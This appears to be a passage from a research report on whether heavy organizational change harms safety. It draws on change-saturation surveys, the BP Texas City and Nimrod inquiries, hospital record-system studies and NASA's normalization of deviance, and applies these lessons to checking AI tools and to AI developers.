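Prosci's *Enough is Enough* (2015) compares change saturation to an overflowing bucket. The bucket's size is the organization's capacity for change, and the water is the disruption from all the changes under way. Prosci, which sells change management services, adds that in most organizations nobody keeps track of all the changes at once. Each project team sees only its own project, while the ward or call center has to deal with all of them.

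Measuring saturation directly would require measuring both an organization's capacity for change and the amount of change it is taking on. Prosci instead asks people whether their organization is near, at or past saturation. The Project Management Institute paper *Your portfolio is ready, stakeholders are overloaded* puts the share reporting saturation at 59% in 2007, 66% in 2009 and 73% in 2011. Prosci's recent leaflet *Can You Afford For Your Change To Fail* puts it at 75%, so it has barely moved since 2011, despite a pandemic that changed how most offices worked. Perhaps organizations have been near saturation all along, or perhaps about three-quarters of respondents will always say there is too much change.

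Some hospitals that answer "near" saturation are coping, but none of these figures separates the hospitals near saturation from those past it.

When the United Nations System Staff College (UNSSC) asked a similar question in 2025, 68% of respondents described their organization as past, at or nearing saturation, an increase of 5% since 2023 (*Navigating complexity, ambiguity and change saturation*, 2026). Over the same two years, the share who named saturation as one of their main challenges rose from 22% to 49%, and the share who named competing priorities and lack of time rose from 17% to 74%. A change in the question or in who answered it probably explains part of these jumps. The sample may also be small, since UNSSC got only 104 usable responses to the first edition of the survey. UNSSC also treats "change saturation" and "change fatigue" as the same thing, so its results can't show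 whether one causes the other.

The research and advisory firm Gartner has published a more dramatic trend. Turner (2022), in *This New Strategy Could Be Your Ticket to Change Management Success*, reports that 74% of employees were willing to support organizational change in 2016 and 38% in 2022. ATD, an association for workplace trainers, also cites Gartner but gives the 2022 figure as 43%, and adds that the average employee went through ten planned changes in 2022, up from two in 2016. Both versions show a steep fall, but they measure willingness rather than capacity, and an employee who opposes a bad reorganization may still be able to absorb it. The rise in planned changes is at least a measure of load.

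The Grossman Group's *Change Tipping Point Research Report*, which draws on a 2025 survey of 905 American employees and 256 business leaders, comes closest to comparing how much change people face with how much they can absorb. The consultancy concludes that employees can absorb one or two major changes a year, that leaders expect three or four in the next two years, and that this pushes organizations past the tipping point. But three or four changes in two years is 1.5 to 2 a year, which is within the stated capacity, so the numbers don't support the conclusion even if people can judge how many changes they can absorb.

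Academic surveys of fatigue cannot fill the gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Change Fatigue, Job Crafting and Associated Factors Among Nurses*, describe saturation as what happens when a new change arrives before people have recovered from the last. They gave the change fatigue scale to 21,588 nurses in Hubei, China, but did not ask how many changes the nurses had been through. Fatigue scores averaged 13.06 among nurses who were very satisfied with their income and 30.16 among those who were very dissatisfied. This suggests that a hospital that pays badly could appear saturated even in a year without any changes.

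Surveys like these are good evidence that many managers and employees feel there is too much change, but they cannot show that load has exceeded capacity. Showing that would require counting the changes that reach each team, tracking a measure such as the error rate or the share of skipped checks, and looking for the load at which it starts to get worse. The consultancies also have an interest in the answer because they sell services meant to fix the problem.

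### Learning to use a tool and learning to check it

The question of how much change an organization can absorb has at least two answers for any new tool, because people may learn to use the tool long before they learn to check it. Cohen and Levinthal define absorptive capacity in terms of commercial use, so by their standard a firm that uses a tool profitably has absorbed it, even if no one there can tell when the tool is wrong.

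Checking is harder to learn because it gives less feedback. People usually find out at once when they press the wrong button, but they may never find out that they accepted a wrong answer.

Suppose a hospital installs a model to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The radiologists learn to use it in an afternoon, because it just puts a colored box on the scan and a score in the corner. But to check it, they need to know how often it misses a collapsed lung in their own patients, on their own machines. If the hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day, 1% of them show a collapsed lung, and the model misses 5% of those, then after 100 days there will have been about 100 collapsed lungs and five misses. With so few misses, the hospital could conclude only that the true miss rate is probably between 2% and 11%. To find those five misses, someone would also have had to read the 10,000 scans without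 relying on the model.

If the vendor updates the model every three months, the count restarts before it has finished. The radiologists would be skilled users all year but would never know how far to trust the current version. More sleep or enthusiasm for the new tool would not help them.

If the hospital keeps the X-rays and their confirmed diagnoses, it can run each new version on the same cases in an hour or so and compare the results. This stored set is absorptive capacity in Cohen and Levinthal's sense, because it is prior knowledge that makes the next change easier to take in. The set takes months to build, and it goes out of date when the hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat different patients.

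An AI laboratory that evaluates its own next model is in a much better position, because its staff built the previous model, know how it failed and still have its tests. If prior knowledge were all that mattered, the laboratory should be excellent at checking the new model. But its engineers will be using that model within days, and some of the old tests will have become too easy.

The growth in models' time horizons gives a rough idea of the work involved. Suppose the laboratory wants 50 new test tasks that would each take a skilled person 27 hours, about the longest time horizon METR has measured for a public model. Having one person do each task once as a baseline would take 1,350 hours. At the doubling rate METR reports, the baseline work for an equivalent set would reach 2,700 hours in less than four months. A laboratory can hire more people, use models to write the tests, or settle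 for fewer tasks. It can also postpone the release, which the hospital cannot do when the vendor sets the schedule, but whether it does so depends on competition as much as on capacity.

Both examples rely on arithmetic. None of the studies above measured how long people took to learn to check a tool, so the size of the gap between the time needed to learn to use a tool and the time needed to learn to check it is unknown. It seems hard to doubt that there is a gap, because using a tool well requires knowing what it does when it works, while checking it requires knowing how it fails.

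### Does constant change train an organization?

A good objection to the idea of a fixed limit is that, if capacity comes from experience, an organization that changes all the time should get better at changing. Cohen and Levinthal's own theory implies this, and they discuss psychologists' work on "learning to learn," in which practice on one task speeds up learning on the next. Vermeulen and Barkema likewise argue that long periods without expansion reduce a firm's capacity. By this reasoning, a hospital that freezes all new software for three years would struggle more with the next system.

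The UN surveys offer weak evidence for this. The share of respondents who rated their organization's "change agility" as low fell from 45% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while complaints about saturation rose. Practice with change could explain both trends, but so could chance, if the samples were small, or differences in who answered.

Gartner (2025) reports that 79% of more than 2,850 employees had low trust in change. It advises leaders to make change routine and train employees' "change reflexes" so that adopting a change becomes second nature. Gartner predicts from its own model that employees will then be three times as likely to adopt changes on time and in a healthy way, but it does not report a trial comparing teams with and without the training.

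A reflex to adopt is also bad for safety because it would discourage the pharmacist who objects to untested dosing software. Practice at adopting changes makes teams better at adopting them, but they will get better at checking them only if someone also gives them time to practice checking.

The psychology behind the objection also depends on enough practice. Cohen and Levinthal cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, who worked mainly with rhesus monkeys. He suggested that when practice on one type of problem stops before the learner has reliably mastered it, little of the skill carries over to the next type. If the same is true of teams of people, six months with each of four AI tools could teach them less about adapting to new tools than two years with one.

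Research on AI adoption in 2025 and 2026 mostly measures how many firms use AI or how strained users feel, so it has not settled whether a firm absorbs its tenth AI tool more easily than its first. The executives in the four-country survey who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week were getting little practice. Gartner lists uneven change among its trends for the age of AI, with some teams moving much faster than others. If programmers practice with new models every day and the compliance staff who audit those models get almost no practice, the organization's ability to use AI will grow faster than its ability to check it.

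The claim that change outruns what organizations can absorb is therefore probably true of some organizations some of the time, but unproven for organizations in general. Rushing does disproportionate harm, but the Dutch firms were mostly well within their limits, and the surveys that put three-quarters of organizations near saturation measure opinion. The claim is more convincing if it is limited to the work of checking tools. A hospital or laboratory could adopt every new tool without visible trouble and still fall behind on knowing when the tools are wrong, which none of the saturation surveys would detect.

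## Safety records during periods of heavy organizational change

Deaths and explosions are harder to misjudge than fatigue or saturation, so they are a firmer test of whether heavy change damages safety. Some of the evidence comes from official inquiries that had wide access to an organization after a disaster. The rest comes from hospital studies that compared death rates before and after a major change.

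### Initiative overload at BP

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) attributed the disaster to "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation." At the board's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chair, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries. Determining the causes of the explosion was outside its charter, so its remarks about change describe only how BP ran its refineries.

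Refinery managers complained to the panel of "initiative overload." For several years, BP's head office had sent the refineries one program after another, on subjects including equipment integrity, safe driving, environmental compliance and the sale of parts of a site. For each program, a refinery had to write plans, carry out analyses and report its progress, with no extra money. Refineries vet equipment changes under management-of-change rules, but head office gave them little help in deciding which of its programs came first.

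Many hourly workers at all five refineries said that the initiatives and their paperwork kept them from concentrating on safety and operations. Many also found it hard to take each new "flavor of the month" seriously. Some of the initiatives were safety programs, and a consultant had reported in 2004 that safety policies and procedures at the Toledo refinery were reaching "a saturation point." So safety work, like commercial projects, can apparently take up too much of workers' attention.

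The panel concluded that the initiatives had overloaded staff "to the possible detriment of process safety," meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. The overload is well documented, since head-office managers agreed with the refineries about it. The harm to safety is less certain, because the panel relied on interviews and documents and did not count the initiatives or check whether safety was worse when there were more of them.

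Texas City's maintenance spending also fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under its previous owner, Amoco. After BP and Amoco merged in 1998, BP challenged every refinery to cut its budget by another 25%. It also eliminated several thousand American jobs and lost several hundred engineers when it outsourced much of its refining technology work. BP's own investigators found that some Texas City employees had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 30 days in a row, though they could not link any particular mistake to tiredness. Any of these pressures could have harmed safety even without new initiatives, and the panel did not estimate how much each one mattered.

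All five refineries received the corporate initiatives, so they allow a rough comparison. The table shows operations staff's average overtime from 2002 to mid-2006, as a percentage of standard hours, and the share of operators who disagreed that their refinery's culture encouraged raising process safety concerns.

| Refinery | Overtime | Operators who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 17% | 1% |
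| Carson | 24% | 8% |
| Whiting | 28% | 9% |
| Texas City | 27% | 23% |
| Toledo | 20% | 30% |

The refineries differed more than the initiatives alone can explain. Cherry Point's staff generally had no complaints about staffing, and the panel believed that the healthy cultures there and at Carson largely dated from before BP bought them. A refinery with enough people and good habits may be able to handle a number of programs that would overwhelm another. Overtime does not explain the pattern either, since Whiting's operators worked more of it than Toledo's and were much more comfortable raising concerns. Still, the panel found that every refinery, including Cherry Point, had sometimes tolerated serious departures from safe practice.

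### The Nimrod and the Ministry of Defence

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, makes a stronger claim about change than the Baker Panel did. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, he concluded that organizational failures were a significant cause of the loss, and that airworthiness was a casualty of the "cuts and change" that began with a 1998 defence review.

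The Ministry of Defence merged the logistics commands of the army, navy and air force into one organization in 2000 and set it a target of cutting costs by 20% within about five years. By 2002 the change program had stalled, so the ministry launched a new one, along with a plan to cut staff by 20% to 40%. More restructuring followed in 2004 and 2005, while British forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan and the 30-year-old Nimrod aircraft had to fly longer than planned.

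Haddon-Cave listed ten ways in which airworthiness checks weakened in this period. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF in 2000. The chief engineer had held regular meetings at which the officers responsible for each type of aircraft had to justify its airworthiness under questioning, and these stopped too. Full airworthiness audits became rarer and did not properly return until late 2005. Headcount cuts removed data analysts who could have spotted trends in maintenance records. In April 2005 the ministry removed a layer of senior officers above the leaders of its aircraft teams, and the Nimrod team's leader told the inquiry that he had felt "abandoned."

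Reorganization can erode safety practice by removing the checks themselves, even when nobody is tired. Once a review meeting is abolished, even an energetic engineer cannot use it to present the Nimrod's weaknesses. The five claims about exhaustion and shortcuts do not cover this possibility.

Haddon-Cave also described distraction, which is closer to this report's question. The Nimrod team's leader was so preoccupied with savings and reorganization that he gave too little attention to the aircraft's safety case, a document meant to identify its hazards and show that the team had dealt with them. The 31-paragraph letter that made him responsible for airworthiness heavily emphasized the change program and covered airworthiness last. There are signs of fatigue too. A 2008 report by the defence company QinetiQ described the sheer volume of change as debilitating for the squadron that serviced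 the Nimrods.

The ministry reorganized largely to save money, so the effects of financial pressure and reorganization are hard to separate. Production pressure may have been the underlying cause and may have caused harm through the reorganization. Some of the problems also predated the changes. In July 1998 a review team reported low staffing, declining experience and falling morale in the Nimrod force, and officials dismissed the warning as "crew-room level, emotive comment." Haddon-Cave acknowledged that it was difficult to identify the effect of any one of the ten weakened checks, but he had no doubt about their combined effect.

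### What inquiries cannot count

Inquiries follow disasters, so they leave out organizations that changed just as much but had no accident. Because of this selection problem, even a very consistent set of inquiries is hard to interpret.

Finding change overload in many disaster inquiries suggests extra risk only if overload is less common among organizations in general. In Prosci's surveys, about 75% of organizations report being near, at or past change saturation. If that figure held for organizations in general and nine out of ten disaster inquiries found overload, overloaded organizations would have had three times the disaster risk of the rest, since (0.90 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.25) = 3. If inquiries found overload in 75% of disasters, overloaded organizations would have had no extra risk, even though each inquiry would still describe a convincing sequence of overload followed by disaster.

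A single inquiry, such as the one into the Nimrod crash, can settle little about how organizational change affects safety. The ministry's reforms created about 100 project teams, each managing a piece of military equipment. Haddon-Cave examined one closely because its aircraft had crashed. The other teams may have coped better with the same reforms, or been equally distracted but luckier.

However, an organization without an accident is not necessarily safe. Auditors called the Nimrod team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust" in February 2004, and another audit in September 2005, a year before the crash, was also favorable. A researcher who surveyed the ministry at that time would probably have recorded the team as an example of successful change. According to Haddon-Cave, audits in those years tended to concentrate on process and procedure, so a team could pass by having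 the right documents. The auditors probably missed real weaknesses, and hindsight probably also made those weaknesses look more obvious than they were, as with the Challenger inquiries.

### New record systems in hospitals

Studies of hospitals avoid much of the selection problem because many hospitals make the same change, and they have enough patient deaths for researchers to measure a difference within months. When a hospital introduces electronic health records, nearly everyone on a ward has to learn new ways to order drugs, read test results and hand over patients.

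Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) studied 17 American hospitals that each introduced a new record system for all their inpatients on a single day in 2011 or 2012. They compared patients insured by Medicare, the public program mainly for older people, in the 90 days before and after the switch, and used 399 other hospitals in the same regions as a comparison group. Barnett had expected "a dramatic spike" in harm, according to MedCity News (2016).

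At the 17 hospitals, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74% to 7.15%, and adverse safety events rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per thousand admissions. Neither rise was statistically significant. Readmissions fell from 19.9% to 19.0%. None of the three changes was statistically significant after comparison with the other hospitals.

This study is the strongest evidence against the idea that a large, sudden change reliably harms patients. It rules out a very large increase in deaths, but it could have missed an increase of a few deaths per thousand patients. A rough calculation from the 28,235 admissions before the switch and 26,453 after it gives a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way. The study also excluded hospitals that introduced their systems in stages, as NEJM Journal Watch notes, so its results may not apply to them.

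A 90-day study also cannot detect the slow damage that the inquiries describe. The Baker Panel observed that BP usually got no bad news soon after a reorganization or job cuts, so BP assumed that its refineries still had the skills they needed. BP realized what it had lost only much later. The hospital study is good evidence about disruption in the first months, and the inquiries are weaker evidence about erosion over years.

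### Three children's hospitals

In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied a children's hospital in Pittsburgh that introduced computerized physician order entry, in which doctors type orders for drugs and tests into a computer instead of writing them by hand. They tested whether the system saved lives among children transferred from other hospitals, and found that the death rate more than doubled. After they adjusted for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

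Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, did not find the same effect in a pediatric intensive care unit in Seattle. Longhurst, Parast and Sandborg reported in 2010 that the adjusted death rate across an entire children's hospital at Stanford had fallen by 20%.

| Study | Patients | Months before and after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
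|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 1,942 transferred children | 13 and 5 | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Del Beccaro and colleagues | 2,533 intensive care admissions | 13 and 13 | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Longhurst and colleagues | 97,495 discharges | 82 and 18 | 1.008 per 100 discharges | 0.716 per 100 discharges |

The Pittsburgh increase is large. At the earlier death rate of 2.80%, about 15 of the 548 children who arrived after the switch would have died, but 36 did. No study in the table had a comparison hospital, though, so some other trend could explain the changes attributed to the software. The five months studied in Pittsburgh might have included an unusually bad season for infections. The Stanford researchers compared their 18 months with nearly seven earlier years, and care could have been improving anyway. The hospital's announcement, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease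 In Mortality* (2010), says other initiatives may have contributed to the fall.

Seattle's result is also less reassuring for transferred children, the group that fared badly in Pittsburgh. Only 284 of the Seattle patients were transfers, and their death rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. If half of them came in each period, the true change could have been anything from a fall of nearly 10 percentage points to a rise of about 3. That range barely excludes an increase like Pittsburgh's 3.8 points.

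### Why one hospital was harmed and others were not

According to *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014), the Pittsburgh hospital's new software was not the only change. Doctors spent more time entering orders and less with patients, and the hospital moved drugs from the bedside to a central pharmacy, which delayed treatment. A child who arrives by ambulance in critical condition may need a drug within minutes, so a delay that would be a nuisance on an ordinary ward could be fatal. The deaths may therefore have resulted from several overlapping changes, though a count of new systems would record only one.

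The number of days spent switching on the software probably matters less than the months of preparation beforehand. The Pittsburgh hospital, where deaths rose, introduced its system hospital-wide in six days, but the 17 hospitals in the Medicare study switched in one day without a detectable increase in deaths. Del Beccaro and colleagues credited their result to careful design and support. Stanford adapted its system to local needs and learned from other children's hospitals that also used Cerner software. Deaths there did not rise even temporarily, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*. The Pittsburgh hospital later identified the causes of its increase and reversed it.

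Some researchers think that Han and colleagues also stopped counting too soon. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, an emergency department study that found no change in mortality, argues that doctors need more than five months to replace routines they developed over many years. If so, the child mortality figures from Pittsburgh may reflect the worst part of a learning period rather than the permanent effect of the system.

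*Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) collected comments from seven specialists on the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies. They considered the studies "almost non-comparable" because their designs and implementations differed so much, and argued that results often depend more on the organization than on the technology. That seems right, though it is partly an explanation after the fact. Nobody randomly assigned hospitals to good or bad preparation, and a hospital whose death rate has fallen will naturally describe its preparation as careful.

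Larger collections of studies mostly point to harm that is rare or temporary. Of the 54 results in *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a systematic review, 23 were significant falls in mortality, 2 were significant rises and 29 were unclear. Hospitals may be less willing to publish a rise, which would bias these results in the opposite direction from inquiries. Another review, *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, includes a large health system where reports about the safety of children's medication rose fivefold after the switch and returned to normal after three months. Staff may have made more errors in those months, or they may only have reported more of them.

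The effect can also last longer than three months. *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (2018) followed hospitals from 2008 to 2013. Each function in a hospital's record system at the start, such as electronic drug ordering, was associated with 30-day mortality 0.11 percentage points higher. Mortality then fell by 0.09 points a year as the functions matured, so the initial disadvantage would disappear in about 15 months. The data covered 3,249 hospitals, according to UCSF (2018), but hospitals did not receive their systems at random.

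Healthcare Innovation's *EHRs Tied with Lower Hospital Mortality, But Only After Systems Have Matured* reports that each new function a hospital added to its record system was associated with a further fall in mortality of 0.21 points a year. This is some evidence against the claim that more change means less safety. The gains were concentrated at small and non-teaching hospitals, where the researchers suspected that a new record system prompted wider efforts to improve care. If they are right, staff there took on more change than the software alone would suggest, and their patients benefited.

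### What applies to AI

The Nimrod findings apply to AI developers and adopters whenever they reorganize. If a company merges two teams, a release review can disappear because no one on the new team is responsible for holding it. The loss might go unnoticed for a long time.

In the Pittsburgh study, Han and colleagues advised hospitals to track deaths as well as medication errors when they introduce an ordering system. A hospital that installs an AI tool to draft discharge letters could likewise find fewer mistakes in the letters but miss that correcting drafts now takes up time its doctors used to spend with patients.

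The comparison with AI is weaker where record systems had time to settle. Hospitals usually keep a record system for years, while a vendor may replace the model inside an AI tool every few months. If staff need about 15 months to make up for the initial disruption, they may never do so with AI tools. That is a guess, since a new model often leaves the screens and procedures unchanged, and the hospitals that added functions every year did well.

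BP and the Ministry of Defence were also cutting staff and budgets, while the leading AI developers have been growing. A growing company is less likely to lose experienced engineers through layoffs, but it may have many new employees who don't know why a check exists. An organization that buys AI to reduce its staff is closer to BP's position, because the people it lets go may be those who could tell when the new tool was wrong.

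Adopters with frequent, countable outcomes could copy the design of the Medicare study. For example, a bank with 40 call centers could introduce a chatbot in 20 of them and compare complaints and wrong payments. This would not work for the worst accidents that a developer's model might cause, which should be far too rare to count over 90 days. Evidence about those will probably come from inquiries, which would have the same selection problem as the Texas City and Nimrod inquiries.

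## Normalization of deviance: how a lapse becomes the standard

The fourth of the five claims is that a safety cut that leads to no accident becomes the standard, which could explain why BP's refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice. The idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger. Her chapter *System Effects* returns to it and compares the loss of Challenger with the loss of Columbia 17 years later.

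### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint between segments of a booster rocket, which rubber seals called O-rings were meant to prevent. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion of the seals on 14 of the previous 24 flights, including nine of the last ten.

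After a flight that damaged the booster seals, engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, followed much the same steps. They recorded the erosion as an anomaly, because the seals were not supposed to erode. They assessed it and tried to fix the cause, for example by adding a heat-resistant putty, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes. A formal review then accepted the remaining risk, and the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, the damage NASA had accepted became the baseline for the next assessment.

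The process is dangerous because the baseline moves. Suppose a seal that should not erode at all loses 0.5 millimeters on one flight, and the reviewers accept it. A loss of 0.8 millimeters on a later flight is only 0.3 more than they have accepted before, and a loss of 1.2 is only 0.4 more than that, so no single decision looks reckless. These figures are invented, but NASA's standard for the joints did move in small steps, from a cautious one in 1977 to a very risky one in 1986.

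In Vaughan's account, the pattern of damage also misled people. A flight with less or no damage often followed a bad one, which convinced the engineers that their latest fix had worked. Some damage occurred in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected it to happen again. As erosion became common, its regularity made the engineers think they understood it. After the accident, a manager responsible for the boosters said that because NASA expected erosion, "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight."

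NASA's staff followed every prescribed procedure, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. NASA classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning their failure would probably kill the crew or destroy the shuttle. That should have held up launches, but managers used the official procedure to waive the constraint each time. An auditor checking for broken rules could catch a software team that releases with one approval instead of two, but would have found no violations at NASA.

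Senior managers did not stop the process either, although they knew about the erosion. NASA's Flight Readiness Review was open and adversarial, but its members depended on the project groups for data and analysis, so each review mostly confirmed the groups' own conclusions. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy." The division of work kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was, even though nobody hid it.

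On the night before the launch, the forecast was about −1°C. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching because they had too little data to show that the seals would work below 12°C. Managers asked them to prove that launching was unsafe, although NASA had once required engineers to show that a flight was safe.

Vaughan's explanation depends on production pressure, but not on anyone being tired. Under that pressure, NASA always stopped flying to repair a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but it did not give up time and money to thoroughly analyze an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Lapses are therefore most likely to become normal when their danger is uncertain. The danger of a skipped review is usually uncertain, because most skipped reviews would have found nothing.

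### Columbia and the fate of the reforms

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punctured the wing. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier flights. NASA originally treated this as an in-flight anomaly but downgraded it to an "action item" months before the disaster. Within days of the accident, shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore held up a large piece of foam at a press conference and said, "We were comfortable with it."

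This happened after extensive reforms. Following Challenger, NASA began recording all anomalies so engineers could track problems over time. It let engineers take part in the whole Flight Readiness Review and gave astronauts a say in the final decision to launch. It also set up a safety office at headquarters, but without the direct authority that the Challenger commission had called for. The safety offices at NASA's centers still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

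Then NASA's budget shrank. The agency cut safety staff and handed more safety work to contractors, and its new tracking of anomalies deteriorated. The shuttle flew safely 87 times between the two accidents, and Vaughan thinks this record revived the belief that it was a proven vehicle, which made the cuts look reasonable. If so, NASA came to see a smaller safety staff as sufficient because flights kept returning safely, just as it had come to accept damage to the seals.

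Change itself may have done some of the damage. NASA used the commission's report as an occasion to make other changes it thought worthwhile. Nobody knows how many it made, or whether some made things worse. NASA also failed to monitor staff losses during a relocation of Boeing, a major contractor, and this weakened the foam analysis Boeing prepared for NASA.

Vaughan, who attended meetings at NASA during its response to the Columbia accident, thought the order to change the agency's culture had produced the same pressure that the investigators had criticized. On December 16, 2003, NASA invited bids to analyze and change its culture, with a deadline of January 6 that it later extended by ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within 36 months. Only 40% of staff answered the contractor's survey.

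Diane Vaughan had unusually good access because she worked on the staff of the board that investigated the Columbia accident. But she warns that an accident draws attention to the reforms that failed and away from any accidents that reforms prevented. The O-rings never destroyed another shuttle. The reforms after Challenger seem to have fixed the seals but only briefly changed how NASA judged ambiguous problems.

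The one piece of quantitative evidence comes from Robin Dillon and three coauthors. According to Sedlar and colleagues, they counted the anomalies NASA reported over time and found a downward trend before each of the two disasters. Dillon's team thought staff had stopped reporting familiar faults. But the count would also have fallen if engineers had been fixing the faults, so it supports Vaughan's account only together with cases like the foam, where documents show people downgrading a problem they had not solved.

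### What 24 safe flights prove

NASA's leaders took comfort from 24 launches without a loss before Challenger, but that record justified little comfort. If every flight independently has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. This falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.117. At 95% confidence, the record was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, or roughly one flight in eight or nine.

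| True chance of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the whole program, a rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, there was about a 70% chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe, so a good early record was likely even with a shuttle that dangerous.

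The shuttle's 24 safe flights were good evidence against a very high failure rate but weak evidence for a very low one. An engineer who initially considered failure rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 equally likely should, after those flights, be about 91% confident in 1 in 100. But an engineer undecided between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 would move only from 50% to 55% in favor of the safer figure. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1%, NASA would have needed 299 safe flights in a row.

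Even this calculation makes the record look better than it was, because it assumes that the next flight will be like the earlier ones, and Challenger launched in colder weather than any of them. It also considers only whether the shuttle came back. Counting eroded seals would have revealed a fault on 58% of flights, which is more informative than a count of 24 landings.

The same arithmetic applies to software releases. A team that has released software 24 times with one approval instead of two, and has had no trouble, can conclude only that such releases probably go wrong less than 12% of the time. If the second approver used to prevent a serious fault in one release out of 50, the team would still have a 62% chance of getting through those 24 releases without such a fault.

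### Near misses in experiments

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people account for luck when they judge a near miss. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which luck had helped to avert failure. Participants in effect judged the manager by luck, because their ratings were similar for a near miss and a success but differed significantly for a failure.

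In a second set of experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They did so because the situation felt less risky to them, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling of risk comes from association and the estimate from applying rules. If so, the false comfort of success is not mainly an arithmetic error, and a manager who showed staff the table above might change their estimates without changing what they do.

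The effect extends beyond space engineers. According to Newswise, the same researchers, with Matthew Cronin, found that risk professionals and members of the public took less protective action against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. People are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and few besides safety professionals routinely treat them as warnings, according to AIHA, an association for occupational health specialists.

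Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, according to Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). The nurse who finds an infusion pump at the wrong rate could truthfully tell colleagues either "we caught it" or "we nearly killed someone." Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) reports that people at NASA recognized more near misses when leaders stressed safety and the significance of the project, which suggests that the bias can change.

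These experiments are good evidence for one step in Vaughan's process, in which a lucky escape makes people more willing to take the same risk again. They do not show a standard slipping over several years, because participants made decisions about scenarios in a short session, and much of this research comes from a single group of collaborators. A real organization also has rules, audits and people who remember past decisions, which could slow the slide. At NASA, however, the reviews sped it up by making each acceptance official.

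### The evidence from other industries

Sedlar and colleagues looked for normalization of deviance outside the space program. They searched four databases in February 2021 and analyzed 33 papers on high-risk industries, 14 of them on health care. The others covered settings including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, railways and firefighting.

The reviewed papers contain many examples. Some clinicians disconnect patient monitors before an operation is over to free the operating room sooner. Train drivers on some routes pass cautionary signals so routinely that the signals have lost much of their meaning. When a barcode scanner malfunctions, hospital staff may skip the scan that checks a drug so they can give it on time. Several papers also warn that a new safety device can encourage shortcuts because people feel protected. An organization that adds an AI reviewer to its human reviewers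 should expect the same temptation.

Sedlar and colleagues sorted the explanations into seven themes: normalization of risk, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, the lack of negative consequences, and how an organization responds to early warnings. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 health care papers. Neither exhaustion nor the pace of organizational change is among the seven themes. The closest is alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms that go off too often, but that is more a response to bad design than a form of tiredness. Authors who approached these cases with Vaughan's theory in mind may not have looked for exhaustion, but its absence is still some evidence against the idea that fatigue drives the normalization of deviance.

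The evidence behind the themes is thin. Of the 33 papers, 21 used secondary data, and many were purely conceptual. Only one researcher coded the text, and nobody has tested the resulting model. The search also has a selection problem like the one with accident inquiries. Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that used the concept, so they were bound to find it in every industry those papers covered. Their review shows that the idea is useful in many settings, but not how often standards slide or how often somebody notices and restores them.

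### Four mechanisms at AI developers

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that companies building advanced AI are drifting in the same way. They drew four mechanisms from the Challenger launch, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The four include production pressure but not fatigue.

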